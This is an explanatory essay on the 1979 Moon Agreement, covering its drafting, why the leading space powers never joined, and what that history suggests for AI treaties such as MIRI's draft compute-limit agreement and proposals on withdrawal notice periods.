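# The 1979 Moon Agreement as a warning about AI treaties without leading powers

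## What does the Moon Agreement say, and how was it adopted?

The Moon Agreement is a 1979 United Nations treaty on what states may do on the Moon and other celestial bodies. It became binding in 1984, but only on the states that joined it, and the United States, the Soviet Union (later Russia) and China never did. In debates about AI governance, it serves as a warning that an AI treaty without the United States and China, where companies build the most capable models, might likewise bind only states with little AI development to restrain.

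A treaty binds a state only if the state consents, usually in two steps. A government first signs to show that it approves of the text, which makes the state a signatory. The state becomes a party, bound by the treaty's obligations, when it later ratifies, normally after some approval at home (in the United States, by the Senate). A state that did not sign in time can instead accede, which makes it a party in one step. The treaty enters into force, meaning it becomes binding on its parties, usually after a set number of ratifications. India signed the Moon Agreement in 1982 but never ratified it, so it is a signatory but not a party. Australia never signed, but it acceded in 1986 and is one of the 17 parties listed in the UN's status table, *Agreement Governing the Activities of States on the Moon*.

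The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which all the leading space powers have joined, was already in place when drafting of the Moon Agreement began. It bars states from appropriating the Moon or any other celestial body and makes the exploration and use of space "the province of all mankind", but it has no rule on resources. According to *Can Space Resources and Common Heritage Be Successful Intertwined* (Bird, 2025), a French delegate asked during the Outer Space Treaty negotiations whether "use" might include extracting minerals from the Moon. The delegate thought the case hard to conceive, and the treaty left the question open. Mining could therefore be read either as free use of the Moon, which was the American view, or as appropriation of part of it.

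### The articles

The UN General Assembly's *Agreement Governing the Activities of States on the Moon* (1979) has 21 articles, many of which repeat or extend the Outer Space Treaty. Parties may use the Moon only for peaceful purposes, may not build military bases there, must publish information about their missions and must open their stations to visits by other parties. Article 1 extends the agreement's rules to every other celestial body in the solar system except the Earth, so provisions on "the moon" also apply to Mars and the asteroids.

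Article 11, the controversial part of the agreement, begins by making the Moon and its natural resources "the common heritage of mankind", a principle under which no state owns a resource and its benefits are to be shared under international rules. Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the UN, had proposed the idea for the deep seabed in 1967 because he was concerned that the few states with the technology would take the minerals for themselves. On one reading that Bird reports, the older phrase "province of all mankind" refers to activities, such as exploration, while "common heritage" refers to material things. But lawyers have no settled definition of common heritage, which *The Moon Agreement Forty Years Later* (Mayer, 2022) describes as "neither clearly defined nor uniformly understood". The drafters of Article 11(1) dealt with this by adding that the heritage "finds its expression in the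 provisions of this Agreement", in particular in paragraph 5, so what it obliges anyone to do depends on those provisions.

In paragraph 5, the parties undertake to establish an international regime to govern the exploitation of the Moon's resources "as such exploitation is about to become feasible". Paragraph 7 lists the regime's main purposes: orderly and safe development of the resources, rational management, wider opportunities to use them, and an equitable sharing of the benefits among all parties. The shares need not be equal, but the sharing must give special consideration to the needs of developing countries and to the efforts of countries that contributed to exploring the Moon. The agreement has no formula for weighing those needs against those efforts.

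Article 18 puts a review of the treaty on the General Assembly's provisional agenda ten years after entry into force. Once the treaty has been in force for five years, a third of the parties can request a review conference if a majority agrees. The conference must also consider how to carry out Article 11(5). Under Article 19(3), the treaty enters into force on the thirtieth day after the fifth ratification. Article 20 lets a party withdraw by written notice, which takes effect one year after the UN Secretary-General receives it. The United Nations table shows one withdrawal, by Saudi Arabia, which gave notice in January 2023 and left in January 2024.

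The treaty creates no mining authority, council, or licensing office, and it sets no royalty rate. It doesn't even include a voting rule for the conference that would design the regime. Roberts Owen, the State Department's legal adviser, told senators in July 1980 that the text did not precisely define "international regime" and that the term might mean no more than new rules of conduct. His testimony, printed in the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation's *The Moon Treaty* (1980), calls for some caution because it is the US government's account of a text it had helped write. For example, Owen held that the parties would have to negotiate in good faith but need not accept any particular regime, whereas Article 11(5) uses the rather stronger wording of an undertaking "to establish" one.

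The treaty also does not plainly ban mining. Under Article 11(3), no state, company or person can own the Moon's surface, its subsurface, or "natural resources in place". American delegates proposed the words "in place", and Owen told the Senate committee that the phrase was meant to let whoever extracts ore own it, even though nobody owns ore in the ground. Neil Hosenball, who led the American delegation in 1979, added that India, Italy and other states had proposed a moratorium on exploitation until the regime existed, but the final text did not include one. Article 11(8) also suggests that mining could begin before then, since it sets standards for "all the activities" concerning the Moon's resources, with no exception for those that begin before there is a regime.

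Critics countered that if the resources are a common heritage, nobody should exploit them without the approval of an international regime, and that a duty to set up that regime just before mining becomes feasible suggests that miners must wait for it. The American reading seems better, because some states asked for a moratorium and did not get it. Not everyone had embraced that reading, though. When asked whether other nations shared the American view of ownership, Owen replied that they did so "perforce", since the negotiating record was clear whatever they might prefer. Three decades later, Williams (2010), in *The Moon Agreement in the Current Scenarios*, still found the interpretation of Article 11 in dispute.

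### The negotiations

The Moon Agreement was drafted in the UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space (COPUOS), mostly in its Legal Subcommittee. The United States had sent the committee a draft treaty on celestial bodies in 1966, but that draft dealt with free exploration and weapons and overlapped heavily with the Outer Space Treaty. Argentina's delegate, the jurist Aldo Armando Cocca, introduced the subject of resources by proposing an agreement devoted entirely to them. *Study of the drafting history of the Moon Agreement* (Marboe, 2019) dates his proposal to 23 June 1970. Cocca's draft made the resources of the Moon and other celestial bodies the common heritage of all mankind and the benefits available to all peoples without discrimination. It also set different rules for resources used in place and those brought back to Earth. Many states, including the United States, supported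 it. NASA's page for *Governing the Moon* (Buono, 2024), a history of the negotiations, calls Cocca the treaty's "single most important author".

The Soviet Union responded a year later, in June 1971, with a draft treaty that covered only the Moon. NZPA-Reuter's *Lunar pact sought* reported at the time that the draft aimed to keep conflict and pollution off the Moon and to outlaw claims to lunar land. The draft deliberately left out common heritage. A Soviet delegate later explained that the basic purpose had been to keep any regime for the use of the Moon's resources out of the treaty.

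The General Assembly asked COPUOS to take up the question in November 1971, and the Legal Subcommittee produced a first working draft in 1972. The delegates agreed on several articles in 1973, but a few disagreements then held up the talks. *Why the Moon Agreement was Adopted Despite Major States' Opposition* (Fukushima and Akiyama, 2026) traces two of them through the UN records. The first was about scope. The United States wanted the treaty to cover all celestial bodies, since robotic missions to Mars and Venus were becoming realistic, while the Soviet Union wanted it to cover only the Moon. The American position prevailed. The United States also wanted every state to announce its missions sixty days in advance. The Soviet Union refused, and under Article 5 states only have to provide information "as soon as possible after launching".

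The United States, perhaps unexpectedly, brought the phrase "common heritage of mankind" into the active negotiations in April 1972, and the Soviet Union objected to it for years. According to Owen's testimony to the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, American officials thought the phrase contained no substantive rules and committed states to little more than a future conference. They also saw the treaty as a chance to confirm that commercial exploitation was lawful, which the Outer Space Treaty had left in doubt. Soviet lawyers argued that only states, not "mankind", could be subjects of international law, and that "heritage" was a philosophical notion with no place in Soviet civil law.

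Informal talks in 1978 resolved the deadlock, and Austria wrote up the results as a draft. The Soviet delegates showed some flexibility on common heritage for the first time, provided that the treaty's own provisions defined the phrase. This condition led to the qualifying clause in Article 11(1), which Marboe attributes to a Brazilian amendment and Owen described as the last concession needed for Soviet support. The Soviet Union thus accepted a phrase it had opposed since 1972 and a resource article it had set out to prevent. The United States kept "in place" and avoided a moratorium, but besides the sixty days' notice, it gave up two points from its 1972 text that do not appear in Article 11: a mention of encouraging investment, and an allowance for a conference on the regime after use of the resources had "already begun".

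Other states pushed as well. COPUOS had grown from 28 members in 1961 to 47 in 1977, and many of the newcomers were developing countries. Hosenball told the Senate committee that states without space programmes felt they had gained little from the earlier space treaties and saw Article 11 as the only provision that gave them a chance to negotiate a share. Kroiß (2026), in *Celestial Aspirations, Terrestrial Realities*, compares the treaty with the New International Economic Order, a set of 1970s proposals to rewrite the rules of the world economy in favour of formerly colonised states, and concludes that both were part of the same broader postcolonial struggle.

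These states needed the superpowers' consent to the treaty. COPUOS works by consensus ("There was no voting", as Owen put it), so a single member's objection can stop a proposal, and the Soviet Union had used that power for years. All 47 members approved the text on 3 July 1979. In the General Assembly that autumn, the draft resolution to open it for signature, the United Nations' *Agreement governing the activities of States on the moon* (1979), had 34 original sponsors, including the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain. The Assembly's Special Political Committee adopted the resolution without a vote on 2 November, according to its report, the UN General Assembly's *International co-operation in the peaceful uses of outer space* (1979), and the full Assembly adopted it on 5 December.

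Fukushima and Akiyama nevertheless argue that the consensus procedure and the new membership made adoption possible even without superpower support. They have a point about the pressure from developing countries, but the list of sponsors suggests that the superpowers lacked enthusiasm rather than support. According to Owen, the United States saw no urgent need for a Moon treaty in 1972 and still saw none in 1979. Sponsoring a resolution that opens a treaty for signature does not oblige a government to sign the treaty, and neither superpower signed.

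The other two leading space powers helped write the Moon Agreement, but China had no visible part in it. China was not a member of COPUOS during the negotiations. It asked for and received observer status only at the June and July 1979 session, which approved the finished text, and observers cannot block a consensus. China was also not among the sponsors in the General Assembly. It had a seat there and could have called for a vote, but adoption without a vote is weak evidence that China supported the agreement.

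### Entry into force

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 was designed not to enter into force without the states that mattered most. It needed five ratifications, including those of the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain. Under Article 19(3) of the Moon Agreement, any five states were enough. The Philippines ratified in May 1981, Uruguay and Chile that November, and the Netherlands in February 1983. Austria, whose draft had been the basis of the final text, was the fifth to ratify, on 11 June 1984, and the agreement entered into force on 11 July. None of the five had ever sent a spacecraft to the Moon. Under the 1967 rule, the Moon Agreement would still not be in force, because the United States, Russia and Britain have not ratified it.

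## Why did the leading space powers stay out, and what became of the treaty?

### The ratification fight in the United States

American opponents of the Moon Agreement began organising before the treaty opened for signature. On 6 September 1979, Leigh Ratiner, a Washington lobbyist and former American seabed negotiator, warned a House subcommittee about the consequences of signing it (Ratiner 1979, *Moon Treaty Attacked in Testimony to House*). He was speaking for the L5 Society, a group of enthusiasts who hoped to build a space colony out of lunar materials. The society had only about 4,000 members, according to Time's *Moon treaty stirs a storm*, but large companies soon took its side. The aerospace company United Technologies ran a newspaper advertisement saying that the treaty would mean "socializing the moon".

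Much of the dispute was really about the seabed. Delegates at the UN Law of the Sea negotiations were drafting rules for mining the deep ocean floor, which they also called the common heritage of mankind, and American mining companies disliked the proposed rules. Multinational Monitor's *Corporations Battle Moon Treaty* (1980) reported that Ratiner had represented one of them, Kennecott Copper, during the negotiations.

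The campaign quickly reached the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, which considers treaties before the full Senate. Ratification needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate. On 30 October 1979 the committee's chairman, Frank Church, and its senior Republican, Jacob Javits, wrote to Secretary of State Cyrus Vance opposing the treaty. They argued that its resource provisions could in practice impose a moratorium on private investment and so favour the Soviet Union. By the following spring three more committee members had expressed serious reservations, according to *Moon Treaty Update* (1980) in the society's magazine, L5 News. President Carter ordered an interagency task force to review the treaty.

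The Senate Subcommittee on Science, Technology, and Space held hearings on 29 and 31 July 1980. Owen, the State Department's legal adviser, told the senators that the administration had no position yet and that he did not expect a decision before 1981. Neil Hosenball, NASA's general counsel, who had headed the delegation that concluded the talks, had to defend the text but could not say whether his government would sign it.

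Hosenball repeated the American reading that miners could own what they extracted and need not wait for an international regime. He then argued that the treaty would give them something close to a mining claim. Under Articles 8 and 9, a party could set up a station on the Moon, occupying only the area it needed, report its location to the UN Secretary-General, and expect other parties not to interfere. Hosenball compared this with mining on American public land, where a miner must file the location of a claim and keep working it, and the claim does not confer ownership of the land. He added that the United States would follow many of the treaty's rules on reporting and non-interference anyway, whereas the Soviet Union would follow them only if a treaty required it to. If, after five years, uncertainty about the future regime was the only thing keeping American companies from investing, the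 parties could hold a review conference. The United States could also withdraw with a year's notice.

Ratiner replied, in the hearing record of the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, that the legal meaning of the words mattered less than what other governments believed they meant. About 155 countries had spent 12 years working out a common heritage regime for the seabed. In those talks, he said, "equitable sharing" had come to mean international taxes and the compulsory transfer of mining technology, and "rational management" had come to mean production limits to protect developing countries that mined the same metals. He argued that the same governments would bring these ideas to a conference on the Moon, where the United States would have one voice among many.

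He also thought the treaty could stop mining without prohibiting it, because no company would invest a billion dollars or more in a lunar mine while diplomats were still negotiating the terms. Directors who tried might face a shareholder lawsuit. Ratiner said the United States had almost never withdrawn from a multilateral treaty, and asked why withdrawing later would be easier than declining to sign now. He proposed that American diplomats return to COPUOS and seek a protocol, or supplementary agreement, that defined common heritage as free access. When the subcommittee's chairman, Adlai Stevenson, asked whether they could get one, Ratiner predicted that they could not in the foreseeable future.

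Ratiner was a paid advocate, but he had a point about the seabed talks, since the 1982 convention they produced did include production limits and compulsory technology transfer. A Moon regime would not necessarily have looked the same. Owen had told the senators that the parties would have a legal right to design something quite different. The argument about investment was harder to answer, because uncertainty about the rules could deter investors even if the rules turned out to be acceptable.

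NASA's administrator, Robert Frosch, found neither side very convincing. Senator Harrison Schmitt, who had walked on the Moon in 1972, compared benefit sharing to a windfall tax on undiscovered oil and asked whether it would have a chilling effect on investors. "Only if you insist upon being chilled", Frosch answered, since investors at home did not know their future taxes either. He described his attitude to the treaty as "massive indifference" and mainly objected that diplomats were writing rules for an activity with which nobody had experience. In written answers, NASA estimated that it could test a system for using space resources between 2000 and 2010, after an investment at least as large as the Apollo programme.

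L5 News' *Moon Treaty Hearings* (1980), an account from Ratiner's own office, gave the society's members all the credit for the administration's delay, though the companies and senators surely deserve some of it. The delay became permanent when Ronald Reagan won the presidential election that November. L5 News' *UN Moon Treaty Falling to US Opposition Groups* (1982), a reprint of a 1981 trade magazine report, quoted officials who called the treaty a "dead issue". A State Department lawyer told the magazine that the task force had never submitted its report. Reagan did not send the treaty to the Senate, and the Senate never voted on it. The United States let the agreement drop in the 1980s without formally rejecting it.

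### The Soviet Union and China

Historians know very little about why the Soviet government did not sign the agreement, although they know a good deal about what its delegates objected to during the negotiations. Fukushima and Akiyama explain the decision through the delegates' resistance to common heritage, a wider scope and advance notice of missions, but their evidence on these points comes from the negotiations. Kichenina (2025), in *Соглашение о деятельности государств на Луне и других небесных телах 1979 г*, a Russian history of the agreement, adds that Moscow wanted to reserve resource activities for states and opposed private ownership of extracted resources. Soviet negotiators had dropped a clause that might have kept private companies out, so Moscow had some reason to regret the final text, though this is an inference from its earlier positions.

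The only evidence about Soviet intentions after the treaty's adoption suggests otherwise. In May 1980 an official in the UN's Outer Space Affairs Division told Multinational Monitor that, as the office understood it, the Soviet Union would sign as soon as the United States did, and another 20 or 30 countries would then follow. This is a second-hand remark from an unnamed official, and it was never tested because the United States did not sign. If the official was right, the American campaign kept out both superpowers and many smaller countries.

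China's reasons are even harder to establish, since it had no visible part in the drafting. It acceded to the Outer Space Treaty in 1983, so it was not avoiding space treaties altogether. But China did not send a probe to the Moon until 2007, and for decades it had little need to take a view on lunar mining. It made its first official statement on how to regulate space resources in March 2024, according to an analysis published by the International Institute of Space Law. In it, China accepted that states may use space resources if they comply with the Outer Space Treaty. *China's submission to the working group on space resources* also proposes that the UN discuss physical resources, such as water ice and lunar rock, and missions that states have planned. On the basic question of whether extraction is lawful, China's view now seems fairly close to that of the United States.

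### Competing explanations

The most familiar explanation is hostility to sharing benefits. This fits the American mining and aerospace companies well, but not the countries that stood to receive the benefits and had no lunar mining profits to protect. Kichenina points out that Argentina, which had first proposed common heritage for the Moon, never joined, and neither did most of the developing countries that had supported the idea.

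Many writers instead emphasise the fear of a supranational authority. The Space Review's *ATLAC and the early emergence of lunar governance* holds that states expected to need approval before doing anything from a body like the one planned for the seabed. Modern Diplomacy's *The Artemis Accords* (2020), which is sympathetic to the treaty, likewise blames the treaty's incompleteness, which left some states afraid of losing sovereignty. The treaty creates no such authority, so this fear depended on its vague terms. An opponent could read a full seabed-style bureaucracy into "international regime", and the State Department could only answer that the words did not require one. The vagueness was hard to avoid because more precise wording would probably have broken the drafters' consensus.

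Fukushima and Akiyama also give weight to the treaty's operational rules, which they think were too detailed for the space powers. This is doubtful for the United States, whose delegates had asked for stricter reporting than they got. The American position on scope had won, and when Stevenson asked what the United States had conceded, Hosenball could name only the loss of some advance notification.

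The lack of any prospect of mining probably explains more than any of these reasons. Nobody had been to the Moon since 1972, and NASA estimated that even a demonstration was decades away. Joining would have hurt a government politically and brought it very little in return. This applied to Argentina as much as to the United States, because there was nothing yet to share. Ratiner himself accepted that states would need an agreement to recognise one another's mining claims "at the appropriate time", but American companies did not need one in 1980.

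A September 1971 memorandum from the files of the National Reconnaissance Office, the US spy satellite agency, also suggests that the stakes seemed low from the start. Officials there thought the Soviet draft largely repeated the Outer Space Treaty and was mostly a "time consumer" for COPUOS. McGill's *The Moon Agreement*, a commentary by two space lawyers, quotes the memorandum and raises the possibility that the superpowers negotiated in bad faith. The memorandum seems better evidence of indifference than of bad faith, because it predates the American proposal on common heritage and both governments then bargained over the text for years.

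Indifference cannot fully explain why the leading space powers stayed out, because they still did not join when interest in lunar resources revived in the 2010s. The most plausible account is that they lost little by staying out while no one was mining the Moon, and that the seabed negotiations gave American opponents a concrete example of what the United States might later have to give up if it joined. The evidence on Soviet and Chinese motives supports little more than a guess.

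### The parties since 1984

After the first five ratifications, other states joined slowly. The agreement had nine parties by the end of the 1990s and peaked at 18 when Armenia acceded in January 2018. No state has joined since. The UN status table now lists 17 parties: Armenia, Australia, Austria, Belgium, Chile, Kazakhstan, Kuwait, Lebanon, Mexico, Morocco, the Netherlands, Pakistan, Peru, the Philippines, Türkiye, Uruguay and Venezuela. According to Kichenina, none of them launches spacecraft independently.

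Eleven states signed the agreement, but France, Guatemala, India and Romania never ratified it. France signed in January 1980 and India in January 1982. A signatory should not act to defeat the treaty's purpose unless it has made clear that it does not intend to join. Of these four states, India is the one whose ratification would matter most, because it has since landed a spacecraft on the Moon.

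The Dutch treaty database also lists Colombia as a party from 21 March 2024, but this looks like a mistake. The UN table does not include Colombia, and the Dutch entry records a ratification with no earlier signature. The entry also has Colombia's membership taking effect on the day of ratification, as happens under the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, whereas states that join the Moon Agreement wait 30 days. Someone probably entered Colombia's ratification of the 1967 treaty under the wrong heading.

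Saudi Arabia is the only state that has withdrawn, although some accounts describe several withdrawals. It notified the UN on 5 January 2023 and ceased to be a party on 5 January 2024. No state had previously left any of the five UN space treaties. The Saudi government gave no reason, but it had signed the Artemis Accords, the American-led principles for space exploration, less than six months before its notice. The McGill commentary suggests that Riyadh may have come to see the treaty as an obstacle to its space programme, acted at Washington's request, or just wanted to tidy up its treaty commitments. The commentary also predicted that Australia, Mexico, France and India would settle the agreement's fate within the year. None of the four withdrew from the agreement or ratified it, and it remained in force much as before.

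### What filled the gap

The United States began to settle the resource question through its own law. The Commercial Space Launch Competitiveness Act of November 2015 entitles American citizens to own and sell the space resources they extract, subject to the country's international obligations. It does not claim territory. Luxembourg passed a similar law in July 2017, and the United Arab Emirates and Japan followed. *The Architecture of Authority in Global Space Governance* (Manoli, 2024) quotes the head of the Emirati space agency comparing space mining to fishing in international waters, where a company owns the fish it catches even though no state owns the sea.

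These national laws permit roughly what Hosenball had said the Moon Agreement already allowed, but they leave out the commitment to build an international regime and share the benefits.

In April 2020 President Trump made the American position explicit in Executive Order 13914. The order said that the United States did not consider the Moon Agreement an effective or necessary instrument, and rejected any attempt to treat it as customary international law, which can bind states that have not joined a treaty. It also said that legal uncertainty, to which the agreement had contributed, was discouraging companies. The United States had never signed the agreement, so the administration's need to disown it suggests that it had some influence on how investors and lawyers saw the law.

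NASA and seven partner countries signed the Artemis Accords six months later. The accords are a political commitment, not a treaty. Signatories agree that extracting resources does not in itself appropriate the Moon, and they promise to inform the UN and the public about their extraction activities. They also say they intend to use their experience to help develop international rules, including at COPUOS. Practice therefore comes before common rules, which reverses the order that critics read into Article 11. The accords affirm four of the five UN space treaties and leave out the Moon Agreement.

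The accords had 24 signatories in May 2023 and, according to Kichenina, 56 by July 2025, more than three times the Moon Agreement's 17 parties. Russia and China have not signed and are planning their own lunar base. At least nine of the 17 parties to the Moon Agreement have signed the accords: Armenia, Australia, Austria, Belgium, Chile, Mexico, the Netherlands, Peru and Uruguay. So have France, India and Romania, which signed the Moon Agreement without ratifying it, and Argentina, where the idea of a lunar common heritage treaty began. Australia told COPUOS that it considers the accords and the Moon Agreement compatible. This is defensible if the Moon Agreement contains no moratorium, but Australia would still have to help set up an international regime once mining was about to become feasible.

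Work on common rules has meanwhile returned to COPUOS. Its Legal Subcommittee has a working group on space resources with a five-year mandate, and The Space Review expected final recommendations in 2027. In February 2025 the committee also set up an action team on how states should consult one another about lunar activities. Its co-chairs come from Romania, which has signed the Artemis Accords, and Pakistan, to balance the American-led and Chinese-led lunar programmes. Both bodies include the leading space powers, and neither takes the Moon Agreement as its starting point.

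### The case that the treaty still matters

Some lawyers still think the agreement offers usable rules. Manoli sees the national laws and the Artemis Accords as the product of private companies' growing influence over space policy. In her view, a small group of states and their companies are making rules outside the UN that will affect everyone. She proposes a legal order that would accommodate both public and private interests, and suggests the Moon Agreement as an inspiration for it and a way to prevent conflicts between space activities. Her argument does not depend on the United States or China ratifying the treaty, because others can borrow its ideas without joining.

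In *Beyond UNISPACE*, O'Brien proposes a more practical plan. Because Article 11 specifies so little, he argues, states could answer the old objections in an implementation agreement, a second treaty that would settle how the first one works. It would confirm that miners own what they remove and let them register temporary priority rights to a site. It would also rule out an international mining company and have developing countries obtain technology on commercial terms. Fees would at first cover only administrative costs, and the parties would decide later whether and how to share revenue more widely. States rescued the seabed regime with such an agreement in 1994, although the United States still did not join.

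The plan shows that the treaty's wording is compatible with private mining, as Hosenball had argued in 1980. But a state that wants only secure title and protection from interference can already pursue these through national law and the Artemis Accords, without accepting a duty to share benefits. O'Brien's agreement would have to offer such a state something more, perhaps recognition of its claims by countries outside the accords. The value of that recognition would depend largely on whether China and Russia joined the agreement.

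The parties could also have acted alone and used a review conference to write rules for lunar resources. Marboe (2019) suggests that their small number might make this tempting. They have not established a regime, and rules written by states without lunar mining programmes would not bind any of the likely miners. The treaty's practical effects are hard to find beyond the legal doubt that Washington complained about and the explanations that governments such as Australia's have had to give. Even O'Brien's group, the Space Treaty Project, which first drafted its model text as an implementation agreement for the Moon Agreement, was by March 2025 proposing one under the Outer Space Treaty instead, which the leading space powers have already joined.

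## What lesson is drawn from it for AI treaties?

Writers on AI governance have made little use of the Moon Agreement, and no major paper on AI treaties appears to build on it. The warning is therefore reconstructed from a general claim about space treaties and from what supporters of AI treaties have written about who needs to join.

Haqq-Misra (2023), in *Constraints on Interstellar Sovereignty*, predicts that new space treaties will attract too few spacefaring states to matter as international law, and cites the Moon Agreement as an example. The Outer Space Treaty, by contrast, has 115 parties, including every spacefaring state. Haqq-Misra also expects major spacefaring states to oppose any new international body with authority over space, and some of them to reject any duty to share resources. Part of the evidence is that the United States, Israel, Turkey and Venezuela remain outside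 the Law of the Sea Convention, which set up an International Seabed Authority. *A pragmatic approach to sovereignty on Mars* (2015) adds that equitable sharing is least popular with states that have invested heavily in space technology.

Haqq-Misra calls these predictions a working hypothesis that may be wrong. They rest on few cases. The UN had produced four space treaties before the Moon Agreement, and all the leading space powers joined those. The Antarctic Treaty also offers a way around the problem. The governments already active in Antarctica negotiated it among themselves, outside the UN, and other states could join later if they carried out research there. Some proposals for AI treaties similarly start with the leading states and bring in the others later.

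### The argument in steps

Applied to AI, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. A treaty binds only the states that join it.
2. If most of the activity it restrains takes place in states that stay out, it restrains very little.
3. The states outside then set the rules that matter in practice, through their own laws and through agreements that they lead.
4. Parties with ambitions of their own begin to find the treaty a burden and drift away from it.

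An AI treaty could have the same mismatch between its members and the countries active in the field. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, published a draft agreement in November 2025 in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The paper describes the United States and China as the centres of most frontier AI development. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. A treaty that left out either country would leave a developer at the frontier, or less than a year behind it, free to continue.

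The claim about who sets the rules fits the Moon well, since national mining laws and the Artemis Accords now cover much of what Article 11 was meant to cover. In AI, leading powers seem to exert influence through access to technology. Chatham House, the London policy institute, observes that most developing countries depend on technology from the United States or China, and that many prioritize access to computing power and training data over writing their own rules. Britain's government promised AI regulation but has concentrated on attracting American investment. This evidence concerns domestic law, but a government that hesitates to regulate at home for fear of losing access would probably also hesitate to join a treaty that its supplier opposed.

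The idea that ambitious parties gradually leave has the least support. Only Saudi Arabia has left the Moon Agreement, while more than half of the remaining parties have hedged by signing the Artemis Accords. Haqq-Misra notes that a state can also stay in a treaty and ignore it. An AI treaty might lose influence over its members in this way even if none of them left.

*Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) suggests that the strongest case for involving more countries in AI governance is that a regime must be global to be effective. It compares AI with climate change and pandemics, where everyone's cooperation matters, and with terrorism and cybercrime, where offenders can move or hide their location. The paper is concerned with the neglect of the Global South, but its reasoning also applies to the absence of the great powers. A treaty without the United States and China misses most of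 today's frontier developers. If those two join but other states don't, the developers may be able to move to a country outside the treaty.

### Harding's more hopeful precedent

Verity Harding, a British technology policy specialist, finds encouragement in the Outer Space Treaty rather than the Moon Agreement. According to Quartz's *How to regulate AI according to the 1967 Outer Space Treaty*, Harding thinks its drafters were shrewd to keep it short and limit it to matters on which world leaders could broadly agree. They did not let "the best be the enemy of the good", and so had an agreement in place before anyone landed on the Moon. Quartz also contrasts the treaty's flat ban on military bases and weapons tests on celestial bodies with the OECD's general statement that AI should benefit people and the planet.

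The Bennett School of Public Policy (2020) at Cambridge made a similar case when it introduced the research project "Lessons from History". Many people in AI doubted that governments could agree even on general principles, given the tension between the superpowers. The school replied that the world of 1967 had been at least as dangerous and complicated.

This is a fair answer to the view that rivals cannot make treaties. The same two superpowers negotiated both space treaties through the same UN committee, so rivalry alone cannot explain why they joined one and not the other. But they agreed in 1967 partly by leaving out resources, which the Moon Agreement later tried to settle. An AI treaty on Harding's model might likewise ban a few things that neither the United States nor China much wants to do, without settling how capable their companies' models may become. Such a treaty could still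 be useful. The ban on nuclear weapons in orbit, for example, binds the states able to put them there.

### How AI treaty proposals deal with participation

People who draft AI treaties tend to look to arms control for precedents. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), a draft moratorium on dangerous AI development, takes principles from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. The United States, Russia and China belong to both. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, accompanies a 2025 book on superintelligence. It also cites the non-proliferation treaty, along with the 1991 START treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated on and off for nine years.

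Under the MIRI draft, an Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the two leading AI states, the United States and China, as its first members. The council could later admit other states with significant power or leverage over AI, but Scher and colleagues want few parties to have a say over amendments, so that the rules can change quickly. The agreement would prohibit anyone from training a model with more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, and would require approval and monitoring for training runs between 10^22 and that limit. Owners would have to keep any group of AI chips equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100s in a monitored facility. Because the United States and China do not trust each other, the draft also supports each government's independent efforts to check on the other.

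Scher and colleagues justify this with rough estimates of how soon others would catch up. If the United States stopped alone, they think the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but could not enforce the halt elsewhere, the next closest developer might reach the same point in a couple of years. They also say that nobody knows how far today's most advanced AI is from superintelligence. On their account, even a treaty with both leading states would only gain time unless it could also restrain developers in the rest of the world.

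Their answer is to put states that stay out at a disadvantage. States that joined could receive security benefits and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Those that refused would face export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment, then possibly economic sanctions, and in the last resort action to disrupt a dangerous project. The Moon Agreement had no such measures. However, the chip controls would work only because coalition members controlled much of the supply chain, and they could not be used in this way against the United States or China if either declined to join.

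Scher and colleagues wrote that in mid-2025 neither government was worried enough about superintelligence to agree to a halt. They expect this to change if leaders come to understand the danger, and they propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. The draft explains why both states must join but relies on their leaders changing their minds, so it leaves the hardest part of the Moon Agreement's problem unsolved.

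Giving two governments control also leaves other countries with less representation. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), a set of case studies of security agreements, lists the balance between global representation and the interests of leading AI nations among the questions that still need work. MIRI's draft strongly favours the leading nations, unlike the Moon Agreement, whose drafters leaned towards representation.

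Finke assumes that the leading powers take part and asks how such an agreement should end. In his scenario, the NATO members (including the United States) and China have signed, but some much less capable states have not. He thinks this is pessimistic, because the signatories would press the others to join, but he wants an agreement that could survive it.

Finke also asks how much notice a state should give before withdrawing. He imagines an outsider that was well behind but now has enough chips to train a model at the treaty's limit and has started building a data centre for them. The signatories need to be free to resume development before the newcomer can overtake them, so the notice period should be no longer than the construction time. Finke assumes that the limit is roughly what one American data centre contributes to a frontier training run. The fastest planned construction time for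 a gigawatt-scale centre is 12 months, but developers have completed one frontier facility in about four. He therefore recommends four months' notice, compared with the year that the Moon Agreement requires. Four months would put the treaty at the 28th percentile for notice length among 86 international agreements in an earlier study.

The figure is based on the assumption that signatories cannot predict or prevent an outsider's build-up. Reliable tracking of chips, as in the MIRI draft, might allow a longer period, and faster construction would require a shorter one. Either way, non-members can shape a treaty even when both leading states belong to it. In Finke's view, an outsider's progress could even count as a fundamental change of circumstances, one of the few grounds on which international law lets a state leave a treaty that has no exit clause.

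Finke also recommends that the parties set up a new organisation when the agreement begins and let it specify, after a fixed period, the conditions for resuming development. This is a little like Article 11, which also left important rules for later. But Finke's signatories would know from the start what they had to stop doing, and only the terms for resuming would be left open.

Another approach is to seek commitments directly from companies. In *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) propose that AI firms sign binding pledges to donate part of their profits if those profits become enormous, for example at least 1 per cent of the world's economic output. They argue that directors of American companies could lawfully agree to this because a windfall is unlikely, so the expected cost is low. Each firm could use a formula to work out in advance what it might owe, whereas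 Article 11 gave states no such formula. The participation problem remains, because a pledge binds only the firms that make it, and the firm most confident of a windfall has the most to lose by signing.

### Binding rules in late 2026

The only binding international treaty on AI is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024. The United States signed on the first day, under President Biden. China is not a member of the Council of Europe and took no part in the negotiations. The convention takes effect after five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. As with the Moon Agreement, none has to come from a leading state.

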